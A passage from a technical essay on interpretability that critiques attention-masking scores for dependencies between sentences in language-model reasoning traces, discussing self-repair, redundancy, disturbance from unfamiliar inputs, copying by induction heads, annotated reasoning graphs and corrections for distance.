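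*MEMENTO* gives an idea of how much information text alone can carry. With recomputed states, the model could learn what the earlier blocks contained only from the text of its summaries, and it still solved 50.8% of the problems. Those summaries were written to preserve the important results, so the text of ordinary traces may carry less. But ordinary traces also repeat results. For example, sentence 33 of the hexadecimal trace restates the decimal value from sentence 32.

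Masking every statement of a value at once would show whether a later sentence depends on that value. Someone has to find all the statements first, though, and it is easy to miss a paraphrase or a number derived from the value. Resampling avoids this search because the model rewrites the later text, but it measures total effects again.

### Running both masks on one trace

Bogdan and colleagues report scores only for the full mask. Adding pairwise scores for the same traces would show which links depend on the target's own attention to the source:

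| Full mask | Pairwise mask | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The target's tokens need to attend to the source themselves |
| High | Low | Relay tokens can supply the content |
| Low | Low | The target doesn't need the content, or the later wording supplies it |
| Low | High | The pairwise mask disturbs the prediction in some other way |

For the link between sentences 12 and 66, a high score under both masks would support the interpretation that the model goes back to its early remark about leading zeros. A high score under the full mask alone would suggest that the idea was available in the states of later sentences. If this second pattern were typical of distant pairs, the long links in the matrix would be real but mechanistically indirect dependencies.

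A low pairwise score shows only that relays can supply the content, not that the model normally gets it from them. The target may be able to get the content both directly and through relays, so that cutting either route has little effect. A third mask would help test this by stopping the sentences in between from attending to the source while still letting the target attend to it, as Kaduri and colleagues did when they stopped the request from attending to the image. If the pairwise mask and this third mask each have little effect alone but the full mask has a large one, either route is enough to supply the content.

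Subtracting the pairwise score from the full score wouldn't give the relays' share, because KL divergences don't add up across routes and the pairwise mask also shifts attention towards the relays, as the two-layer example showed. Adjacent sentences are a useful check on the code because, with no sentence between them, the two masks must give the same score.

Finding out which tokens act as relays would take a different experiment. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying the residual stream of a single reasoning token into the final position of another run, to test whether it contains enough information for the model to produce the answer. A similar test on the 53 sentences between 12 and 66 could start with a full mask on sentence 12, then restore the original states of one sentence at a time. If restoring a sentence brought back the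 prediction of "leading zeros", that would show its tokens can carry the idea.

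## Whether compensation or unfamiliar inputs distort the score

Even when a mask fully blocks a sentence, the score can understate or overstate dependency. If something else compensates for the missing sentence, the target's predictions barely change and a real dependency looks small. If the model handles text with a missing sentence badly, the predictions change anyway and two unrelated sentences look connected.

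Most of the evidence on compensation comes from removing parts of a network rather than parts of a text, so it does not apply directly to masking.

### Self-repair inside the network

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, meaning how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. They also measured it by how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

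For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. It had been expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage later layers that rely on it. In the paper's examples, removing an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feedforward networks, which normally push the preferred token's logit down, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, can't explain why the model tolerated the damage, because the model was trained without it.

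Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where the first term is the change in the correct token's logit and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

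Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes leaving the logit higher than before the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have more effect on the logits. Their rough estimate is that this accounts for possibly 30% of the repair. Another part came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop when the head is removed.

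### Repair that hides an effect and repair that doesn't

Those cancelling neurons raise the question of whether self-repair always misleads. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Compare that with a later component that does nothing until the early one is missing, and then adds 0.7:

| | Early component | Later component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
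| Cancelling, intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cancelling, early component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, early component removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The logit falls by 0.3 in both cases, and by Rushing and Nanda's definition both contain 0.7 of self-repair. In the cancelling case, the early component's presence raised the logit by a net 0.3, so removing it gives the right net effect. The removal understates the early component's contribution only in the backup case. McGrath and colleagues drew the same distinction with a pair of toy models.

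Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly cancelling. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then weakened and reversed those neurons' signal in steps, and measured how 81 later units responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68, which they call counterweights, worked against it. A backup that switches on when needed should produce a flat line and then a rise. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation.

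The count covers only units selected because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so it doesn't show how common counterweights are elsewhere. The featured counterweights also crossed zero once the signal was weak or reversed enough, and then supported the verdict, so whether a unit cancels or backs up can evidently depend on the strength of the intervention. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two responses in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, increased contributions from later components accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more removed, these increases accounted for at least twice as much repair as reduced opposition did.

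### Backup heads under partial and full masks

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing these three heads changes the original 2.57 margin between the two names' logits by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

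A researcher who masked "Mary" in only the first three heads would get a low score even though the answer plainly depends on that word, because the other eight heads could still attend to it. This is the main danger of partial masks. Choosing the heads carefully doesn't remove it, because a backup head may look unimportant until the other heads lose access to the word.

Under a full mask, no head can attend to "Mary", so backup heads can't copy it. A full mask amounts to deleting the text, so every component runs as usual on a shorter input. The model can compensate only by using the other sentences or facts stored in its weights. For example, if the mask hides "7 times 8 is 56", the model can still predict the 56 in "56 plus 4 is 60" by combining an earlier plan to multiply 7 by 8 with the stored product.

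Models are fairly good at recovering from damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the correct answer. The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage grew. Garg and Beck note that knowledge from training may have helped, so they also trained small attention-only models on undamaged number sequences. These models also recovered from missing or altered numbers. Disabling four, six or all eight attention heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so the recovery didn't depend on specialized heads in one layer.

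As with restated text, the resulting low score misleads only a reader who takes it to show where the model got the content.

### When either of two sentences is enough

Compensation from other sentences is most serious when two of them independently support the same conclusion:

1. n is divisible by 4.
2. n ends in 8.
3. So n is even.

Suppose the model gives "even" a probability of 0.98 and "odd" 0.02. Masking either of the first two sentences alone doesn't change these probabilities, but masking both changes them to 0.5 each.

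Now suppose the first two sentences are "n is divisible by 2" and "n is divisible by 3", and the third concludes that n is divisible by 6. Here the conclusion needs both, so let the probability of "6" fall from 0.98 to 0.5 if either is missing. The KL divergences at the deciding token, in nats, are:

| Sentences masked | Either is enough ("even") | Both are needed ("6") |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.60 |
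| Second | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both, minus the two single scores | +0.60 | −0.60 |

The bottom row measures the interaction between the two sentences, which is positive when either can replace the other and negative when both are needed. In the first case, single masks are misleading because "even" appears to have no source. Bogdan and colleagues' caveat about several sufficient causes applies here because their matrix contains only single masks.

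A single mask also can't distinguish sentence 1 from an irrelevant remark such as "Let me continue", because both score zero. Gong and colleagues similarly prove that, in a network, a perfectly dormant backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when each is removed alone, but still differ once the primary components are gone.

This situation arises in reasoning traces whenever a model checks its work by a second method. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, two derivations of the decimal value support a late sentence that relies on it, in addition to any sentences that repeat the value.

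Recent work on reasoning models suggests that such redundancy is common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted one step at a time from traces that four models wrote for MATH-500 problems. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of these single-step deletions left a judge's answer unchanged. This could mean that most steps are useless, or that the remaining steps can compensate for a deleted one.

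Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, help to separate the effects of compensation and unfamiliar inputs. They took traces from five reasoning models and cut each one off where it first contained enough to reach the answer. They then deleted steps cumulatively, keeping each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. On MATH-500, deleting steps in random order removed 67% to 78% of them, depending on the model.

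That is less than the 90% that could go one at a time, as expected if some steps are dispensable only while others remain. But the two papers used different models and criteria, so the gap is only suggestive. A comparison within the second paper is stronger evidence. For the OLMo model on MATH-500, the steps left over made up 18% of the text when the researchers ranked the steps by the model's internal gradients, 22% when the order was random, and 34% when another language model did the ranking. If each step were either necessary or unnecessary regardless of the others, the order would make no difference. Chance variation between attempts could explain some of the spread, but probably not a near doubling.

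According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. With two routes, a step can therefore look decorative even though the model reasons through it. This bound holds only if the routes share no steps. For example, two derivations that start from "x is 3" would both fail without that sentence.

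### Masking sentences jointly

The remedy is to mask sentences together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An average *Thought Anchors* trace has 143 possible sources, which form 10,153 pairs and 477,191 triples. A researcher can sample pairs, as AttriCoT's extended version does, but a sample may well miss the few pairs that matter.

The method of Gong and colleagues suggests a more targeted search. They remove a known set of heads, then measure how much the effect of removing each other head grows. For sentences, the procedure would be:

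1. Mask one source, A, and take the resulting predictions as the new baseline.
2. Keep A masked and mask each other source in turn.
3. Subtract each source's ordinary score from its score under the new baseline.

In the "even" example, sentence 2 scores 0 ordinarily and 0.60 when sentence 1 is masked, a difference of 0.60. For "Let me continue", the difference would be about 0. Each choice of A requires at most 142 more passes, which is practical for a few links that matter to an argument.

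On GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how much their effect grew separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by single removals scored 0.603. The researcher still has to choose A, and if three sentences are each sufficient, masking A and one of the others will again change nothing.

### A filler experiment with small effects

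The multiplication tests on Qwen3-235B in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* show how hard it can be to interpret a mask that changes little. In these runs, the researchers stopped about 100 tokens of filler from attending to some or all of the text before them:

| Worked examples | Filler | Text hidden from the filler | Accuracy without filler | With filler | With filler and mask |
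|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Digits of pi | The examples | 70.3% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| Ten | Counting | The examples | 70.3% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| None | Counting | Everything earlier | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

The paper puts the effect of these masks at 1% to 2% at most. This may mean that the filler doesn't need the earlier text, or that the model compensates for its loss. The design allows either explanation because the mask applied only to the filler, so the answer tokens could still attend directly to the question and the examples.

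In the first two rows, filler didn't improve accuracy, so there was no gain for the mask to remove. The third row is more informative because filler raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and nearly all of that gain remained when the filler couldn't attend to the question. Under the mask, at least, the gain can't have come from work on the particular problem. The researchers suggest a redistribution of attention or an effect of position instead.

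Differences of one or two points could also be due to chance. In a further series of tests with counting filler and no examples, accuracy without any mask varied more than that between runs, from 47.2% to 50.8%. Accuracy can also miss changes that KL divergence would register, since a mask can shift many probabilities without changing which answers the model gets right.

### How an unfamiliar text raises the score

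If 100 tokens of filler can improve accuracy without attending to the problem, predictions can change even when the available information doesn't. In the same study, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems after ten worked examples, but its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers added a list of animal names as filler. The model had stopped using the short answer format and was producing long outputs. The animal names contained nothing about the problem, yet they would have scored very high on a measure based on changed predictions.

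Masking creates unfamiliar text of its own, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge without estimating how much it adds to the scores.

Masking the source sentence leaves a gap in the position numbers. If the source occupies positions 101 to 130, the nearest earlier token visible to the token at 131 is at position 100, whereas in training the token directly before it was always visible. Some heads attend mainly to the preceding token, and Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that later components don't seem to compensate when such heads are lost. The disturbance should be worst right after the source, and may inflate the scores of the sentences immediately following it. Deleting the source and renumbering the remaining tokens closes the gap, so comparing the scores from deletion and masking gives a rough estimate of the gap's effect.

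Later layers may also receive unfamiliar outputs from the attention heads, because the softmax moves the masked sentence's share of attention to text that a head usually ignores.

The text may also refer to something that the model can no longer see. Consider this trace:

1. Let y be 5.
2. Then y squared is 25.
3. Separately, 7 times 6 is 42.

The third sentence doesn't involve y. But masking the first sentence leaves y undefined in the second, so the model may assign more probability to an objection at the start of the third. Suppose the probability of "Separately" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, that of "Wait" rises from 0.05 to 0.4, and that of all other words falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The divergence at that token is 0.34 nats, even if the prediction of 42 doesn't change. Only the scores for individual tokens would show that the divergence comes from the opening word and not from 42.

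Garg and Beck's experiments with number sequences suggest that unfamiliar inputs can substantially lower a model's accuracy. The larger of their small models got half of its answers right when about 40% of a sequence was damaged. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% damaged and was no worse on intact ones. Even the badly damaged inputs must have contained enough information for many correct answers, so part of the original failure came from the model's inexperience with damaged inputs. The extra training may also have taught it new ways to fill gaps. The model has four million parameters and only continues number sequences, so it is very different from a reasoning model.

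Rushing and Nanda warn that removing components can create internal states that no input could produce. This risk is lower with a full mask, which produces the same states as a real, shorter text except for the gap in position numbers. Under a partial mask, some heads process a text that includes the source while others process one that doesn't, which no ordinary input would cause.

Their results give another reason to apply the mask before the softmax. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. Replacing the head's output with output from other text reduced the normalisation divisor on 91% of these tokens, while replacing it with zeros reduced the divisor on all of them. Zeroing the attention weights after the softmax is a step towards zeroing the head's output.

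### When the absence of attention carries information

Hiding a sentence not only removes information but can also give the model false information, because the absence of attention to a token can also be a signal.

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in a two-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers. The method takes a component's output and searches for other inputs that produce nearly the same output. Whatever those inputs have in common is the information the output contains.

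In one sum, a head at the equals sign attended almost entirely to an 8, the tens digit of the second number. Its output should then have contained only the 8. But in all the inputs that produced similar outputs, the other tens digit was at least 4, so the two digits added up to more than ten, with a carry into the hundreds. When Huang and colleagues constructed sums in which the other digit was lower, the head distributed its attention differently. Its attention to the 8 alone had in effect encoded that the other digit was large enough for a carry.

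If the other digit is 6, it already receives almost no attention from this head, so masking it changes almost nothing and the score is close to zero. Yet the head's output depends on that digit, since a 1 there would have changed it. If the digit is 1, the correct sum of the tens is 9, with no carry. Masking the 1 removes the attention that distinguishes this case, so the output may resemble the one for a digit of 4 or more. The model would then act as though there were a carry.

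Masking a whole sentence can change what the rest of the trace implies. Suppose a trace gives 12 as the answer, followed by "That fails the second condition". Masking the objection leaves text in which 12 appears correct. A high score for a later sentence would reflect a real dependency on the objection, but the size of the score would depend on how strongly the remaining text supports 12.

Ahmad and colleagues give a way to express how far from neutral a removal is. They compare a component's activation on a statement, $a(x)$, with its activation on a version that has the opposite truth value, $a(x')$. For any value $v$ that a researcher puts in its place, they define the dose

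$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the opposite one has −1, and the neutral midpoint has 0. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 6. Setting the neuron to zero to remove it gives a dose of −1.5, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would.

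Masking a sentence likewise doesn't control what the model infers in its place. With "x is 3" hidden, the model relies on whatever value the rest of the text suggests. The score is small if that value is 3 and large if the text points firmly to 5, even though the target sentence may use x in exactly the same way in both cases.

### Controls for both errors

A researcher can estimate how much of a score comes from disturbance alone by masking control sentences that shouldn't matter to the target. These need to resemble the source in number of tokens, distance from the target and share of attention received. If the source scores 0.08 and the control sentences score between 0.05 and 0.07, most of the 0.08 is probably disturbance. The matrix of single masks already contains these scores, so the comparison doesn't require running the model again.

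Deciding which sentences are irrelevant is harder, because the method is supposed to find that out. One way around this is to insert a neutral sentence of the right length, run a new baseline pass with it in place, and then mask it. Any change must then come from the disturbance caused by masking or from the generic effect of extra text, which the filler experiments show isn't always zero.

Studies of network components already use matched controls. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from an image model with making changes of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the block computed. It found that compensation depends on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real copying heads in depth, damage to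 the task and effect on the output. Removing those sets identified the backups with an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 0.94 for the real set, so an equally severe disturbance elsewhere didn't reproduce the result. A claim about a link between sentences should pass the same kind of test.

Another control replaces the source sentence instead of masking it. Changing "x is 3" to "x is 4" leaves no gap in the positions and gives the attention heads a normal sentence to attend to. A paraphrase such as "the value of x is 3" shows how much the predictions change when only the wording does, and any larger change from "x is 4" reflects the content. However, the rest of the trace is still based on x being 3, so the line "So 2x is 6" now contradicts the text before it. The model may react to this contradiction, which is also an unfamiliar input. Substitution also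 tests only the difference between two particular values, whereas masking tests whether the target needs the sentence at all.

Masking two sentences together reduces the risk of missing a dependency, but it hides more text and so increases the risk of disturbing the model. To test whether B can stand in for A, a researcher can compare masking A and B with masking A and an irrelevant sentence about as long as B. In the hexadecimal trace, sentences 32 and 33 both state the decimal value. If masking both has a clearly larger effect on the confirmation in sentence 59 than masking 32 and an unrelated neighbour of 33, the joint mask would show how much the confirmation depends on that value.

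## Whether high scores mark reasoning or only nearness and shared wording

Even without leaks or disturbance, a high score may have little to do with reasoning. Sentences tend to affect the predictions for their close neighbours, and a sentence that repeats an earlier phrase becomes harder to predict when a mask hides that phrase. Either effect can raise the score even when the later sentence doesn't build on the earlier one. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a separate record of which sentences build on which.

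### Graphs of reasoning steps

In *ReasoningFlow*, Jinu Lee and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a large record of this kind. They split traces into steps and linked earlier steps to later ones. Most steps are whole sentences, but "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two because its halves serve different purposes. Each link has one of 14 labels for how the steps relate, such as a premise and its result or a plan and the step that carries it out. For each step, annotators look for the smallest set of earlier steps that contains everything needed to judge it.

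Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement on links was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then had Google's Gemini models label 1,260 traces from five language models, a total of about 247,700 steps.

The resulting graphs are sparse. A step has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links on average, depending on the model and task. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote about 456 steps per AIME problem. A trace of that length has nearly 104,000 pairs of steps, but only about 600 to 900 of them, less than 1%, are linked.

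### Masking scores against the nearest steps

Lee and colleagues ran the masking method from *Thought Anchors* on traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model. The traces covered AIME and the science questions in GPQA. They ranked the pairs by masking score, using the logarithmic mean, and tested how well the ranking predicted the links in their graphs.

Such a test measures precision, the share of selected pairs that have a link, and recall, the share of all linked pairs that are selected. Selecting more pairs captures more links but usually also adds more false ones.

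The main baseline was a rule that ignores the content of the trace and links every step to the K steps just before it. In a trace with 456 steps and 684 links, K = 1 selects 455 pairs. If 300 of those pairs are actually linked, precision is 66% and recall is 44%. Raising K gives a precision-recall curve to compare with the masking scores.

The masking scores predicted links better than chance, but no better than the nearest-steps rule for either model on either dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores predict links mainly because of distance.

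The result doesn't quite show that masking scores add nothing to distance, because two rankings can do equally well using different information. Suppose 10% of sentence pairs five steps apart have a link, but 40% of those with unusually high masking scores for that distance do. The scores would then add information to distance, even if they ranked other pairs so badly that they did no better overall. Comparing pairs at the same distance would reveal this. The comparison of masking with resampling also lacks this control.

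The ranking could be wrong for adjacent sentence pairs. Code that substitutes a tiny number for the undefined logarithm at the first token after the source would lower their scores, although they are among the pairs most likely to be linked.

Lee and colleagues also inspected 30 pairs that ranked in the top 0.01% by masking score (about ten pairs in a QwQ trace of average length on AIME) but had no link in the graph. They attributed seven to annotation errors. The other 23, or 76.7%, joined steps that were unconnected or connected only through other steps. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

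Some of those 23 may still be real dependencies. For example, given the steps "Let y be the number of red balls", "There are 5 of them" and "So 2y is 10", an annotator might link the third step only to the second, even though the third also uses y, which the first defines. Lee and colleagues don't say how many of the 23 were connected through other steps. They also checked only pairs without a link, so their results don't show how often a very high score marks a real dependency.

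### Whether an annotated link shows what the model used

One could defend masking by pointing out that an annotated link records how a reader understands the text. The model may have produced the step in some other way, so the link isn't a causal ground truth.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) supports this reply. It calls a step decorative if the step has minimal causal effect on the model's answer. The paper measures this effect by slightly changing the numbers in a step, stopping the trace there and making the model answer at once. It does this both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers changed too. A decorative step can look like an essential premise to a reader, and so have links in a graph.

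Similarly, in *ReasoningFlow*'s graphs for reasoning models, the final answer was still correct about 30% of the time when a chain of links led to it from a wrong step. Some of these answers may have been lucky, since GPQA is multiple choice, but in other cases the model probably didn't rely on the wrong step that the text appeared to use.

This reply explains low masking scores between linked steps better than it explains high scores between unlinked ones. If hiding one step greatly changes the predictions for another, the second depends on the first in some way. When a reader sees no connection between them, something other than the visible argument must explain the score.

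The automatic labels are also imperfect. Against the human annotation, the best Gemini model scored an F1 of 0.646 on links. The comparison with masking only requires the model to find links, and this score understates how well it does so because a correctly detected link with the wrong label counts as an error. When a person corrected 30 of the automatic graphs instead of labelling the traces from scratch, the F1 was 0.869, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this method inflates the score. A weaker model, with an F1 of 0.583, labelled 289 traces on which the better one repeatedly failed.

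Random labelling errors would hurt the nearest-steps rule as well as the masking scores, so they can explain why masking did badly but not why it failed to beat the rule. To explain that, the errors would have to favour nearby steps, and they may well do so. The labelling prompt says that sources usually lie close to the step that uses them, except in restatements and comparisons with earlier claims. This could lead the model to pick the nearer source when the choice is unclear.

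Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the opposite advice when they asked it to list dependencies in their own traces. They told it "Do NOT forget about long-range dependencies" and asked for a comprehensive list. The two prompts would probably produce different graphs for the same trace, and the nearest-steps rule would probably do worse on the graph from the second prompt.

Other annotation rules put masking at a disadvantage too. Under the guide, when a trace states a premise twice, annotators link later steps to the original, not the restatement. In the hexadecimal trace, a later step that uses 419,430 gets a link from sentence 32, but sentence 33 repeats the number and may keep the score for that link low. If masking sentence 33 had a larger effect, the comparison would count that as a false link. Another label links two conclusions that the model reached independently, so there is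 no reason to expect the second to depend on the first.

The 31 hand-labelled traces would make a fairer test, because no prompt influenced the labels. They come from QwQ-32B-Preview, whose weights are public, so anyone could compute the masking scores. But the human annotators followed the same rules about restatements, so using these traces would remove only some of the bias.

As it stands, the comparison is good evidence against using a raw masking matrix to show which steps of an argument depend on which, but weaker evidence that the scores reflect only the distance between sentences.

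### Repeated phrases in legal reasoning

JeaniceK and colleagues found another reason for caution in their project on legal reasoning. They used 92 criminal cases that Claude Opus 4.5 invented and focused on 18 where the model's verdict varied between attempts. To compute the dependency scores, they removed each sentence outright from traces by R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Neighbouring sentences dominated the results, but some distant pairs stood out. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in the home of a defendant who says it was for his own use. Sentence 3 of the trace gives the prosecution's point that the amount exceeds the 28-gram legal threshold. Sentence 19 returns to the threshold and adds the drug paraphernalia. Sentence 19 depended noticeably on sentence 3, but both contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that simple copying explains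 this link and several others.

They suspect induction heads, a type of attention head described in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). If the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. When the model reaches "prosecution" in sentence 19, such a head can attend to the "says" that followed "prosecution" in sentence 3 and raise the probability of "says". Deleting sentence 3 removes this effect.

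Copying alone can produce a very high score. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tests induction heads on a series of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that copies perfectly can predict all of the repeat. If a researcher masked the original series, the model would have to guess each token of the repeat from the whole vocabulary. With that paper's vocabulary, the score would rise to about 10.8 nats per token, although the text contains no reasoning. Ordinary models copy less well as the distance to the original grows, so this is an upper limit.

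Shared wording also attracts attention when distance is held fixed. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares a head's attention to tokens that follow a matching phrase with its average attention at the same distance. Attention increased with match length in all 13 heads it singles out for this behaviour, and in some it rose about tenfold between one-token and two-token matches. A shared phrase such as "The prosecution says" should therefore attract more attention than a single shared word. But the researchers didn't disable any heads, so their figures don't show how much the matches affect predictions. They also found that classic one-token induction accounts for under 2% of attention in ordinary prose.

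Traces can repeat a lot of text. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured copying in long mathematics problems by the overlap of ten-item sequences of text. In all seven models, accuracy was lower in traces with more overlap, and two Qwen models solved no problems at the highest overlap levels. Masking attention between sentences in such a trace might reveal many strong links even though the reasoning was making no progress.

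JeaniceK and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed sentences from the indictment instead of the trace. The removals most affected sentences that restated the missing fact. Even the more distant effects seemed to be on later restatements rather than on inferences from the fact. Finding the inferences would probably require removing the restatements as well.

They also joined high-scoring pairs into chains, with a penalty for adjacent sentences. In the cocaine case, the chain runs through sentences 3, 17, 18, 19, 24, 25 and 26, from the legal threshold to a leaning towards innocence. The chain reads well, but so would many other sets of sentences taken from a coherent text and kept in order. Four of its six links join adjacent sentences, despite the penalty.

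### Telling copying from use

Copying can be part of reasoning. A step that uses the number 419,430, for example, would naturally copy it from an earlier line. Whether the copying counts as part of the reasoning depends on whether the target needs the content of the copied words.

Scores for individual tokens would help to show whether a link reflects phrasing or content. It reflects phrasing if removing sentence 3 mainly lowers the probability of "says" after "The prosecution", and content if the removal leaves the model's probabilities more evenly split between an amount above the threshold and one below it. Another test would be to paraphrase sentence 3 without the shared phrases and check whether the score stays high.

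A third option is to disable the suspected heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares disabling induction heads with disabling the same number of random heads in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the base of the model in the legal project. If the link from sentence 3 to sentence 19 nearly vanished without the induction heads but remained when random heads were disabled, copying would be the likely cause.

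The links in the *Thought Anchors* case study seem to depend less on shared wording. Of the five that Bogdan and colleagues highlight in the hexadecimal trace, only the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 connects sentences that share a distinctive phrase ("leading zero"). The link from sentence 32 to sentence 59 connects a sum to "That seems correct", so copied wording can't explain it.

The same trace allows a more direct check of whether copying dominates the scores. Sentence 58 repeats the sum in sentence 32 exactly, and sentence 59 reads "That seems correct". If copying dominates, masking sentence 32 should affect sentence 58 far more than sentence 59. The matrix contains both scores, but Bogdan and colleagues discuss only the one for sentence 59. A low score for sentence 58 would be harder to interpret, because the model could also redo the addition from sentence 57.

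### Correcting for distance

Some researchers now build a correction for distance into the score. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), R1-Distill Qwen-14B played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each thirty rounds long, against opponents that each used one of five fixed strategies. The model wrote a reasoning trace for each round. In a round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, but if both defect, both do worse than if both had cooperated.

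To find dependencies within a trace, they deleted each sentence in turn and took the plain mean of the KL divergences in every later sentence. They then divided each score by the average score of all pairs in the same trace at the same distance:

$$R(s \to t) = \frac{D(s \to t)}{\bar D(d)}, \qquad d = t - s$$

They count two sentences as causally dependent if this ratio is at least 8. With invented scores for two pairs, the calculation looks like this:

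| Source and target | Distance | Score (nats) | Average at that distance | Ratio | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 21 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | No |
| 5 → 21 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | Yes |

The adjacent pair has a much higher raw score than the distant pair, but its score is only twice the usual score for neighbours, while the distant pair's is nine times the usual score for sentences sixteen apart. Dividing each score by the usual score at that distance removes the average effect of nearness, so the nearest-steps rule could no longer match the scores simply because both favour neighbours.

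But the correction also removes real dependencies when they are common, as in an argument where most steps follow from the previous one. Suppose a share *f* of adjacent pairs have equally strong dependencies and the rest score zero. The average is then *f* times the strong score, so each strong pair has a ratio of 1/*f*. Under these assumptions, the dependencies survive only if at most one pair in eight has them. If a quarter of sentences build on the one before, the ratio is 4 and the method discards them all.

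The cut-off also becomes stricter at long distances, because there are fewer pairs and the average includes the pair under test. With *n* pairs at a given distance, no score can be more than *n* times their average, so a ratio of 8 is impossible with fewer than eight pairs. In a trace of 50 sentences, that excludes every pair more than 42 sentences apart. With sixteen pairs, a score must be 15 times the average of the other fifteen to reach a ratio of 8.

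The correction doesn't deal with shared wording either. In the harder games, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that about half of the trace consisted of backtracking and reviewing the history round by round. These reviews tend to repeat the same phrases with different numbers. Distant pairs that share a formula could easily stand out from other pairs at the same distance, as the two sentences about the prosecution did.

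Ratios are sensitive to any disturbance that raises all the scores. If each score in the table rose by 0.02 nats, the distant pair would have 0.11 against an average of 0.03, a ratio of only 3.7. The link would disappear even though the order of pairs at that distance would stay the same.

For this reason, a cut-off chosen for deletion may not suit masking. Goodall and colleagues compared the two methods on 325 sets from essays, each with two premises and a claim. Their measure uses log probabilities instead of KL divergence, and masking raised its estimates by 5.5 to 5.9 bits per token. Deleting a premise gave about 0.8 bits, while masking it gave about 6.6. They attribute the increase to the altered position numbers, and say that masking would have reversed one of their conclusions. Their setting differs from a reasoning trace, but the size of the increase is a reason not to use the same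 cut-off for both methods.

### Correcting for position

Nguyen and colleagues use a different correction in OBC-Prune, their method for shrinking reasoning models. They give each sentence one score, the average divergence over all later tokens, and subtract the average score of the sentences before it:

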